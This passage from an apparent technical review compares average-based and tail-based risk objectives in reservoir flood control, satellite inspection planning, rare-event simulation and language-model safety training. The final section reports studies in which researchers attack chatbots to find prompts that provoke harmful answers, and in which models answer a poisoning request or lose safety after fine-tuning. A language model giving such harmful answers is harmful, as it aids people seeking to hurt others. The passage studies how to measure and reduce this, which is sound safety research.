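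The worst-case and percentile formulations also differ in the penalty, the length of the runs and the statistic, and only the percentile formulation has a limit on the 100-year flood. Some of the difference in safety therefore comes from this limit, which rejects unsafe policies outright. Adding the same limit to the worst-case formulation would better isolate the effect of averaging.

### Why the worst case is unstable

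Almost every policy scored worse on the worst-case objectives in the larger test, as expected, because a maximum can only stay the same or rise as more years are added. The 50 original runs cover 1,000 years, so their most extreme flood is typically about a 1,000-year flood, while the larger test covers 100,000 years.

This mattered little for hydropower. Production can't fall below a certain minimum, and the ranking of the policies barely changed. Flood damage has no such bound, and the policies' ranking on it did change. Some that had looked poor in the first test did relatively well in the second. Policies from the other three formulations got worse on this objective to a similar degree. Quinn and colleagues conclude that the objective itself was at fault, since these policies could not have overfit to it.

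Suppose, for illustration, that a flood becomes ten times rarer with every extra half metre of water level, and that the 1,000-year flood is 2.5 metres above the alarm level. The 100,000-year flood is then 3.5 metres above it. If damage grows with the fourth power of this height, the worst damage in the larger test is (3.5/2.5)⁴, or about 3.8, times as high under the same policy.

Two samples of the same size can also give different results. In this example, the highest level in 1,000 years varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 28 centimetres, enough to make the damage a third lower or a half higher. The search uses the same simulated years for every policy, so the policies it keeps depend on a handful of floods, and it might have kept others with a different set.

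The level that only 1% of years exceed is much steadier, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. About ten of the 1,000 years exceed it, so no single flood determines its value. It also doesn't rise systematically as the sample grows.

### Percentiles as a middle course

The percentile objectives performed well in the larger test, but for hydropower, policies chosen for their worst first percentile had poor average production. Policies chosen for average production still did fairly well in a bad year, so an average seems a reasonable way to state the hydropower goal, even though it works badly for floods.

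The expected value formulation combines the two by using averages for power and water and a percentile for floods. Its policies gave worse flood protection in the new simulations than in the original ones, which Quinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Policies that used percentiles for every objective didn't have this problem. Adding the standard deviation of hydropower helped somewhat, but the policies with the steadiest production produced even less power on average than the percentile policies. A standard deviation also counts unusually good years against a policy, as described in the Fishwood case.

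A percentile doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond it. The risky policy from the first section has a disaster in one run out of 1,000, so its safety value at the worst first percentile is 0, and it would rank above the steady policy. On the Red River this omission did little harm, because policies that lowered the 100-year flood also made larger floods less likely. Free space in a reservoir helps against both. The link wouldn't hold for a separate kind of disaster, such as the collapse of a dam. Quinn and colleagues suggest simulating the best policies over many more years before choosing one, to see what a 500-year flood would do. CVaR, covered in the satellite case, accounts for the outcomes beyond the percentile by averaging them.

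### What later studies add

*Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) describes expected annual damage as common practice in flood risk management and uses a similar measure for a chain of hydropower dams. It evaluates policies on the years 2002 to 2015, but a 14-year period has only a 13% chance of including a 100-year flood.

Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, compare average cost with CVaR for a hydropower reservoir in New Zealand's Waitaki catchment. In their model, electricity from fuel costs $50 per megawatt-hour and unmet demand costs $1,000, so the rare disaster is a drought. Giving more weight to the tail means burning fuel sooner to save water, even while the lake is still fairly high. This keeps the reservoir fuller, which is the opposite of Hoa Binh, where guarding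 against floods means keeping the water lower.

Khojaste and colleagues report costs for a second case, gas plants that back up offshore wind. They fitted the model to data from 2006 to 2020 and simulated operation up to 2023, leaving out 2014. These totals compare a policy that minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of costs with one that minimises average cost:

| Simulated years | Change in unmet demand | Change in total cost |
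|---|---|---|
| 2006–2020 | −38% | +14% |
| 2021–2023 | −91% | +0.2% |

In the years used to fit the model, the cautious policy did much worse than the policy based on averages. In the next three years it did almost as well, because the policy based on averages left so much demand unmet. Three years are not much evidence, but they are consistent with the Red River result that policies based on averages can do worse in conditions they weren't built for.

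Sometimes both ends of a distribution are dangerous. *Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity* (2026) studies how much of a river to divert into a side channel. If X is the flow and c the share diverted, then (1 − c)X stays in the river, and the aim is to minimise

E[g(|c − ĉ|)] − λL + ηH

Here ĉ is a target share and g is a penalty for missing it. L is the average of the lowest flows left in the river, and H is the average of the highest, each over a chosen share of cases. For hydropower, the target is close to 1, and the term with L guards against taking too much water. For flood control, the side channel should normally stay almost empty, so the target is close to 0, and the term with H rewards diverting the largest flows. The planner still has to choose λ and η, which set how much each tail matters compared with the ordinary effort of diverting water.

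The choice of statistic can matter for other systems too. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) examine when different measures of robustness agree or disagree on which plan is better, with case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

### What a real system shows, and what the simulation omits

The Red River failure was unintended, unlike those in the vaccine and treatment cases, where researchers chose the numbers so that averages would mislead. The simulated flows imitate real records, and the penalty came from officials who wanted to prevent floods. The simulation also shows large reservoirs spilling while small ones have room, a physical cause of the failure that a table of outcomes couldn't contain. But it covers only one river basin, so it can't show how often minimising expected damage goes wrong elsewhere.

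It also assumes that the climate of 1960 to 2010 continues. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring How Changing Monsoonal Dynamics and Human Pressures Challenge Multireservoir Management*, dropped this assumption. They used worst first percentiles for all objectives, then tested the resulting policies in 1,000 scenarios with different river flows, evaporation and demand for water. Each policy met the goals for floods, power and water together in only about 10–30% of the scenarios. These figures are not probabilities of success, because the scenarios aren't equally likely. Even the most robust policy for floods only just kept the 100-year flood below Hanoi's dikes under past conditions. Any increase in average flow, in the strength of the monsoon cycle or in the variation between years brought its chance of doing so below 95%.

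Many climate projections move into this danger zone by the end of the century. AFD's *Increasing flood risks in the Vietnamese Ca river basin* (2026) also projects large increases in flood flows for another Vietnamese river, the Ca. A percentile computed from past flows is therefore reliable only if future flows resemble them. Herman, Quinn and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Climate adaptation as a control problem* that uncertainty about climate and human behaviour together makes it impossible to identify a single optimal adaptation plan.

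Forecasts could ease the conflict between power and safety, because an operator who trusts a storm warning can keep the reservoirs fuller and empty them in time. The Red River policies respond only to storage, date and, in the 2017 study, current inflow. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) extends the same search method to learn how to use forecasts as well, and tests it on floods and droughts at Lake Como in Italy. But forecasts can be wrong, and *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) discusses how methods for planning under deep uncertainty could help operators who rely on forecasts.

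Both Red River studies also assume that the four reservoirs follow the computed policy in perfect coordination. Real operators have discretion and may earn money from power while others bear the flood damage. VietNamNet's *Flood control or energy greed* argues that Vietnam should replace flexible guidelines for dam owners with precise targets, and leave any flexibility to state agencies. It points to China's Three Gorges Dam, which must lower its reservoir to 145 metres in the flood season to leave room for 22 billion cubic metres of water. Operators give up some power every year under a fixed limit like this, but it is much easier to enforce than a formula with 176 adjustable numbers because compliance is easy to check.

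## Satellite inspection: reading a return distribution

Averages can mislead even when a single number combines all the objectives. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) trained a program to plan routes for a spacecraft that inspects satellites and debris. The mission's return is the value gained from successful inspections minus the value lost from failed ones.

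### The task and the learning method

The spacecraft starts beside one of five targets in low orbit and has 25 days to inspect the others. Its engine can change its speed by 324 metres per second in that time. Crossing the full range of altitudes and orbital inclinations would take 341 metres per second, so the spacecraft often has to skip some targets. Each target has a value between 1 and 4.

At the start, two of the four remaining targets are high-risk, for example because they tumble. An ordinary inspection always returns the target's value v. A high-risk inspection returns v + 2.5 with 85% probability and −8 with 15%. For a target with a value of 2.5, the averages are:

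Ordinary: 2.5

High-risk: 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (−8) = 3.05

A planner that looks only at averages therefore prefers the high-risk inspection.

Abdin's program uses a quantile-regression deep Q-network (QR-DQN). For each target it could visit next, the network predicts 200 quantiles of the return still to come, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 99.75%. The 10% quantile of a return distribution is the value that 10% of returns fall at or below. Training shifts each estimate towards observed returns, weighting returns above and below it differently. For the 10% quantile, a return below the estimate lowers it about nine times as much as a return above raises it, so the estimate settles where roughly 10% of returns lie below it.

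The program then picks the reachable target with the highest score:

score = mean − λ × variance

The high-risk inspection above has two possible results, 13 apart, so its variance is 0.85 × 0.15 × 13² = 21.5. Its average is 0.55 higher than the ordinary inspection's, so the ordinary inspection scores better once λ exceeds 0.55/21.5, or about 0.026. Abdin compared λ = 0, which ignores risk, with 0.1 and 0.3.

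### What caution bought

Abdin trained three networks for each λ and tested each network on the same 4,000 simulated missions, giving 12,000 evaluations per λ. A "mission loss" here means a return below 0, not the loss of the spacecraft.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 10% quantile | Chance of a mission loss | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% | 2.47 |
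| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% | 2.99 |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% | 2.77 |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% | 2.52 |

Increasing λ from 0 to 0.3 cut the chance of a mission loss from 12.9% to 7.5% and raised the worst return from −22.6 to −14.8, but reduced the mean return by about a quarter.

The policy trained with λ = 0.3 earns less on average than choosing targets at random, so an operator who saw only the means would think that training had failed. The return distribution shows that, in exchange for the lower mean, nine missions in ten return more than 2.42. Most of the lost value comes from the top of the distribution, where high-risk inspections succeed.

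A cautious policy may make fewer inspections partly because of a rule in the simulation. The spacecraft has to keep inspecting as long as it can reach another target, and after three inspections the last target is always high-risk. A cautious policy can avoid that target only by using up its budget on longer flights. If the spacecraft could stop early, it would probably give up fewer inspections by being cautious.

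The distribution doesn't show how many inspections failed, because Abdin's return adds value and failure together. A return of 1 could be one routine inspection of a minor target, or a failure at −8 and two successes worth 9 in total. An operator who considers a failure twice as bad as the simulation assumes can't recalculate the results from these returns and would need a joint distribution of value and failures.

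### Equal variance, different tails

With so few targets, Abdin could also list every possible order of visits, an average of 12.5 per mission, and compute the highest mean return for each level of variance. The learned policies achieved 94–96% of the maximum mean return for their level of variance.

But the policies with the highest means had worse tails. At a variance of about 20, they lost the mission 11.6% of the time and had a 10% quantile of −2.49, compared with 7.5% and 2.42 for the learned policy. Ranking by mean and variance would therefore select a policy that loses the mission more often.

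Abdin attributes this to a difference in what each variance measures. The computed policies minimise the variance over all missions together, which includes differences between missions with valuable and poor targets. A policy can reduce this variance by earning less when the targets are valuable, without reducing the risk of failure. The learned policies penalise the uncertainty that remains once the targets are known, and most of that comes from high-risk inspections.

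### Which statistics a rare disaster moves

Suppose an inspection plan returns (8, 0) in 90% of missions and (3, −5) in the other 10%. The first objective is the value of the data and the second is damage to the spacecraft. Adding them gives a total of 8 or −2. Now consider two changes, each affecting one mission in 1,000:

- a disaster, where (0, −500) replaces (3, −5)
- a windfall, where (500, 0) replaces (8, 0).

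| Statistic of the total | Original plan | With the disaster | With the windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 5% quantile | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Loss probability (total below 0) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Variance | 9 | 266 | 252 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −2 | −12 | −2 |

The quantile and the loss probability don't change, because the disaster replaces a result that was already bad. A loss probability with a lower threshold would reveal the disaster, since the chance of a total below −100 is 0 for the original plan and 0.1% with the disaster.

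Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, rises almost as much from the windfall as from the disaster, similar to the standard deviation in the Fishwood case. With λ = 0.1, adding the windfall lowers the mean–variance score from 6.1 to −17.7, although no mission gets worse. Abdin's simulation has no such windfalls, and only failed inspections give negative returns, so the variance penalty there applied mainly to low returns.

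CVaR is the only statistic in the table that moves a lot for the disaster and not for the windfall. The worst 5% of missions consist of the 0.1% with the disaster and another 4.9% with a total of −2:

CVaR = (0.001 × (−500) + 0.049 × (−2)) / 0.05 = −12

CVaR depends on the share of worst missions it averages over, and for the worst 1% it is −52. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) recommends tracking each objective separately during evaluation, and suggests using either CVaR or a direct check for rare catastrophic rewards.

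In the linked rewards case, the clinic's two policies have the same marginal distributions, so computing CVaR separately for each objective gives the same values for both. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as a bad joint result before computing CVaR.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, object that mean–variance methods use only two features of the distribution, and that CVaR often leads to plans that a decision maker would want to abandon halfway. They prefer exponential utility, which turns a distribution of returns R into

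(1/β) × ln E[e^(βR)]

A negative β penalises bad results, and the penalty grows exponentially with their size. With β = −0.1, the original plan and the windfall plan both score 6.4, while the disaster plan scores −431. With β = −0.01, the disaster plan scores −8. Using such a sensitive measure requires a good reason for the chosen β and a reliable estimate of the worst outcomes.

### Claims that distributions are easier to understand

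Researchers who study multi-objective methods often say that return distributions help people understand policies. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022) write in *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* that these distributions "can easily be interpreted by a system expert" and can warn an operator about unusual events before a decision. Their experiments used simulated wind farms with four to ten turbines and did not test these claims with operators. The ESR sets were so large that the paper plots the policies as expected value vectors and shows return distributions for only one policy.

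Röpke and colleagues similarly suggest giving users a policy's variance and CVaR "to enhance interpretability", but they evaluated their algorithm on simulated problems. For problems with a single reward, *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that learned distributions make a policy's decisions much easier to understand, and supports this with plots of those distributions.

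A return distribution also doesn't show what a policy does to get its returns. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the submarine problem with treasure on both sides of the map. Some policies collect nearly the same treasure in nearly the same time but go in opposite directions, one perhaps into hostile waters. Nothing in the problem is random, so their return distributions are as similar as their averages. The paper also presents a tool that flags such pairs for a person to inspect. Mone and colleagues checked its results by watching videos themselves and did not run a user study.

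### How people read uncertainty displays

The best evidence that ordinary people can use a distribution comes from a problem much like the commute at the start. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, had 408 people decide when to leave for a bus. Each person saw one of ten displays and made 40 decisions. They earned coins for time spent at an activity or at their destination, lost coins for waiting at the stop, and received a cash bonus based on their coins. After each decision, they saw when the simulated bus came.

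The control group saw only the most probable arrival time. Another group saw a quantile dotplot, which shows a distribution as 50 stacked dots, each standing for a 2% chance. By the end, the dotplot group's choices were worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than the control group's (95% interval: 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent. People who saw CDF plots did nearly as well. Text that gave a single probability was less reliable. People who were told the time at which the bus had an 85% chance of still being on its way did about as badly as the control group, while those given a 60% or 99% version did much better.

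*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) notes that every distribution in this experiment had a different mean, so a perfectly rational reader could have worked out the whole distribution from the mean alone. The dotplots must therefore have helped by making the information easier to use. Return distributions could help more, because policies with the same mean can have very different tails.

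But the successful display would hide a rare disaster. In a 50-dot plot, the inspection plans with and without the disaster both have 45 dots at 8 and five at −2. Practice wouldn't help much either, because someone who makes 40 decisions will probably never see a one-in-1,000 outcome. Dotplots also need explaining. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants were unfamiliar with them and found them fuzzier than density plots, but ranked them as more concrete after an explanation.

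Showing a different part of a distribution can change people's decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people decided whether to switch off a power line before strong winds. They were more cautious when a chart showed the range containing 95% of forecasts than when it showed the middle 50%. One explanation is that people check whether the shaded range crosses the danger line, in which case the designer's choice of range partly determines their decision.

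### User studies of learned policies

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested whether seeing outcomes helps people understand a learned policy. Participants watched a simulated car on a motorway and judged which of two rewards, such as those for speed and for changing lanes, had more weight in its program. Some saw videos of what happened after the chosen action and after the next-best one. Others saw bars showing the expected future reward of each type, which are the entries of an expected value vector.

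| Display | Correct answers, study 1 (115 people) | Correct answers, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Bars with expected rewards | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

Showing averages and outcomes together clearly worked better than showing either alone. Amitai and colleagues describe the videos and the bars as better than guessing even alone, which can only be true if the questions had more than two possible answers. In the second study, where people tried all three explanations, 53% ranked the combination last, so people's preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them. The videos showed single outcomes rather than distributions, so the results provide little evidence about tails.

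Other results are mixed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) gave 124 people reward bars, maps of what the program was attending to, both or neither. Only the group with both understood the program significantly better than the group with neither. *ACTER* (2024), a study with 60 people, found that showing non-experts which earlier actions would have prevented a failure did not help them diagnose and correct it.

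*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) provides some support for showing joint information. Twenty people answered questions about how several agents coordinate, and they did better with a summary of the agents' joint behaviour than with each agent's most likely task sequence shown side by side. The separate sequences can mislead because the agents' individually most likely behaviours may not form the most likely combination, much as marginal distributions can mislead about joint returns.

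None of these experiments asked people to choose between policies by comparing joint return distributions. A good display would probably help with common outcomes, but it is still unknown whether it would help an operator give the right weight to a disaster with a probability of one in 1,000.

### What 12,000 runs can miss

Reading a return distribution carefully does not remove errors in the distribution itself. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the distribution and its quantiles as estimates from limited data, subject to error. For common outcomes in the satellite study, these errors are small. If the 12,000 evaluations were independent, the estimated 7.5% chance of a mission loss would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The real margin is probably somewhat larger, because the three networks were tested on the same 4,000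 missions.

Rare outcomes are a different matter. The chance that an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 never occurs in 12,000 independent runs is

(1 − 0.0001)^12,000 = 0.30

An outcome that doesn't occur in n runs could still have a probability p above zero. The chance of seeing no occurrences is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n. For 12,000 runs, that is one in 4,000.

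For example, the worst return under λ = 0 was −22.6, which must come from three failures and an ordinary inspection worth 1.4. The worst return under λ = 0.3 was −14.8, and three failures always give a total of −20 or less, so none of those missions had three. The cautious policy may never attempt three high-risk inspections, or it may do so rarely and have been lucky. From the returns alone, the operator can conclude only that three failures probably happen in fewer than one mission in 4,000.

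Seeing an event once also gives only a rough estimate of its probability. One occurrence in 12,000 runs is consistent with a probability between about one in 470,000 and one in 2,200. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, or about a million runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the simulation, then corrects for the change. Each run gets a weight:

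weight = probability of the run in the original simulation / probability in the altered one

The average of the weights, counting runs without the event as 0, estimates the event's true probability.

Suppose a disaster requires two independent faults, each with a probability of 1%, so it happens once in 10,000 runs. If we raise both probabilities to 50%, it happens in a quarter of runs, and each of those runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which is the original probability. With 12,000 runs, the standard error is only 1.6% of the true value. Ordinary simulation would need about 40 million runs to be as precise.

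The method assumes that we know the original probabilities and can make every route to the disaster common enough. Suppose a third fault, with a probability of one in 10,000, causes the same disaster by itself, and nobody thought to raise its probability. The true risk is then about two in 10,000, but there is a 30% chance that the third fault never occurs in 12,000 runs. If it doesn't occur, the estimate will be about half the true risk, and its small standard error will make it look precise. In long missions, the weights also multiply at every altered step, so a few runs can largely determine the estimate.

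### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory extrapolates from the bad outcomes that did occur to worse ones that didn't. For many distributions, the amount Y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A negative ξ means losses have an upper limit, and a positive ξ means very large losses are relatively common. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

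Suppose 120 of 12,000 runs exceed the threshold, and σ is 5. The loss that only one run in 100,000 exceeds then lies this far above the threshold:

| ξ | Distance above the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 19 |
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 75 |

With 120 such losses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09 if the true ξ is 0, so all three rows are roughly compatible with the same data. The estimate of the extreme loss could be off by a factor of two.

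The method assumes that the runs are independent or nearly so, that they come from the same distribution, and that the threshold is high enough for the formula to fit. Most importantly, it assumes that worse outcomes continue the pattern of the bad ones already seen. This is fairly plausible for river floods but less so for inspection missions, where each extra failure lowers the return by at least 9. In the plan with the rare disaster, a sample that missed the disaster would have a worst total of −2, and no curve fitted to that sample would predict a total of −500.

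### Events outside the simulator

Neither importance sampling nor extreme value theory can find an event that the simulator cannot produce. If an event's original probability is 0, its weight in importance sampling is also 0, even if the altered simulation includes it. Extreme value theory only extrapolates from the simulated losses.

In Abdin's simulation, the spacecraft loses 8 points when an inspection fails and then flies on to the next target. It never collides with a tumbling satellite, gets destroyed or leaves debris. At most three inspections can fail, so no mission can return less than −23.

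An operator can still calculate how likely a missing event would have to be to change the decision. For the target valued at 2.5, the high-risk inspection scores 0.55 points more on average than an ordinary one. If a collision would subtract 1,000 points, a probability of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800 inspections, would cancel this advantage. Engineers may be able to judge from past missions and near misses whether the real risk is clearly below that, although such records are also limited.

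The display can also show their doubts about the simulator. In experiments with 923 people in total, Fygenson and colleagues found that participants took account of how confident the forecasters were, which was separate from the statistical uncertainty in the chart. Several visual designs had much the same effect as a written note. The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might respond differently.

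## Language models: average harm and the worst answers

A chatbot should be helpful and harmless, but these objectives can conflict. Someone who asks how to pick a lock may be locked out at home or planning a burglary, so a full answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. The outcome also depends on chance. Developers don't know which prompts people will type, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers.

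Developers often adjust language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. With a single score, the people comparing answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two objectives:

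1. Crowdworkers compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also label each answer safe or unsafe.
2. A reward model learns to score helpfulness, R, and a cost model learns to score harm, C. A higher cost is worse, and 0 is the boundary between safe and unsafe.
3. The language model trains to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

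Dai and colleagues originally wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where the average is over both prompts and answers, and d adjusts how strict the limit is. Training maximises E[R] − λE[C]. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. At any given λ, the utility R − λC is linear, so only the averages matter, as with the linear utilities in the first section.

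Alpaca-7B is a small early chatbot. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of its answers harmful, down from 53.08%, and its answers also became more helpful. Some of the improvement came from the training prompts. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that provoked harmful answers, then added these to the training data.

### How safe answers offset harmful ones

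Suppose two models answer the same four prompts, with these invented costs:

| Prompt | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | −12 | −3 |
| Advice on a sore throat | −10 | −2 |
| How locks work | −8 | −1 |
| How to poison someone | 10 | −2 |
| Average cost | −5 | −2 |
| Average of the costs above 0 only | 2.5 | 0 |

Both models meet a limit of 0 on average cost, and model A has the better average even though it helps the poisoner. Its very safe answers to the other prompts offset the harmful one. But the person who gets the soup recipe gains almost nothing from a cost of −12 instead of −3.

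Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee to the cost limit, but the limit still applies to the average, so a model can meet it with high confidence and still answer the poisoner.

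### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the average cost with the average violation, which is the last row of the table:

E[R] − λE[max(C, 0)]

RePO counts negative costs as 0, so they can't offset positive ones. In each batch, it trains on helpfulness alone for safe answers, and on both helpfulness and cost for unsafe ones. The weight on cost, λ, grows with the average violation up to a fixed maximum and never falls.

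For a fixed λ, this is ESR with the utility function R − λ × max(C, 0), whose slope changes at C = 0. It still averages over violations, so one answer with a cost of 100 counts as much as 100 answers with a cost of 1. The average violation is 0 only if every possible answer is safe. Language models usually give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so training can bring the average close to 0 without reaching it.

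Peng and colleagues used prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset and the same reward and cost models for every method in this table. They also used GPT-4 to judge answers, mostly to other prompts, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the cost model's.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
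| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Alpaca's average cost was far below 0, yet 9.4% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that to 3.9% with a slightly lower average cost, so most of the improvement probably came from the worst answers. For Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter limit on average cost might have achieved some of the same gain. The Alpaca comparison has a different weakness, because Peng and colleagues used the publicly released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own.

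Another experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below 0, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost didn't make the model safer, because it already met the limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

### Two sources of spread

A harmful answer can come from a prompt the model always handles badly or from an unlucky sample on a prompt it usually handles well. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts many times each, and 1% of all answers are harmful. Each harmful answer gets a harm score of 100, and every other answer gets 0.

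| Statistic | One prompt always gets a harmful answer | Every prompt gets one 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR of all answers together, worst 1% | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR for each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR of the prompts' average costs, worst 1% | 100 | 1 |

A filter can block a single bad prompt, but not every prompt. If each prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who submits the same one 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

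RePO penalises violations from either source, but it would penalise both models in the table equally. Methods that pool all answers have the same limitation.

### Training on the worst answers overall

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate batches of answers to different prompts. They train on whole batches at first, then gradually narrow the selection to the lowest-scoring answers, so that early training also includes successful ones. Because each batch mixes prompts, the lowest scores come mainly from difficult prompts.

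One of their tasks is to continue a film review in a positive tone, however negative its opening. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average score was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with their method. These averages group answers by prompt, so they show an improvement on difficult prompts but can't show whether unlucky answers to easy prompts improved. The task has no separate helpfulness score, but the model became worse at predicting a sample of normal text. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it does this, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

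Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use stochastic dominance, the comparison of whole distributions from the vaccine case. Their method, called RAD, pools the costs of answers to all prompts and compares their quantiles with those of the model before this stage of training. If Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, the basic version requires

∫ max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ 10

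This limit is weaker than dominance, because it adds up the improvements across quantiles and ignores the quantiles that get worse. Suppose the limit requires an improvement of 10, and the old model's costs were all 0. A new model with a cost of −11 on 99% of answers and 1,000 on the rest would pass, because its improvements total 10.89. A limit that required the average cost to fall by 10 would reject it, because its average cost is only 0.89 lower. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee of lower risk depends on the worsened quantiles disappearing, which they say typically happens by the end of training.

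Other versions of RAD give more weight to the high-cost quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each version. The last column gives wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training | Safe answers (cost model) | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / losses |
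|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | Lower | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | Similar | 28% / 20% |

With equal weights, RAD was no safer than Safe RLHF, as expected from such a weak limit. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but gave fewer unsafe answers, so a developer comparing average costs would have picked the model that gives unsafe answers more often. Exponential weights gave nearly the same safety as CVaR, with no clear loss of helpfulness.

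### Limits for separate prompts

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address only differences between prompts. They consider a fairly safe model that can lose some of its safety when trained on a new task. For each of 5,000 prompts, they measure the degradation Δ, the fall in the log-probability of one fixed safe answer. They allow at most 5% of prompts to have a Δ above 0.1.

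A yes-or-no count gives training no gradient to follow, so they replace it with a stricter condition:

average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05

Since 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) = 10Δ, this is the same as

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

So with these settings the method limits the average violation, much like RePO, and improvements on some prompts can't offset losses on others.

In the main test, half of the new training examples were harmful. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, where the harmful share is the proportion of 700 dangerous prompts that got a harmful answer:

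| Training on the new task | Harmful, after maths | Maths accuracy | Harmful, after sentiment task | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 17% | 35% | 94% |
| Ordinary | 64% | 63% | 55% | 97% |
| With the limit | 36% | 27% | 34% | 96% |

The limit reduced performance slightly on the easy sentiment task and substantially on maths. The larger Qwen-3.5-9B lost no accuracy in maths, scoring 33% under the limit and 30% without it. Its share of harmful answers was 55% both before and after maths training, but the tail worsened, with the 90th percentile of the harm probabilities assigned by the automatic judge rising from 0.78 to 0.86.

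*Every Sample Counts* (2026) goes further and requires the probability of a refusal to be above a threshold for each unsafe prompt separately. A high refusal probability on one prompt therefore can't make up for a low one on another. The model may still sometimes fail to refuse a prompt, as long as the probability of refusal is above the threshold.

### Unlucky answers to the same prompt

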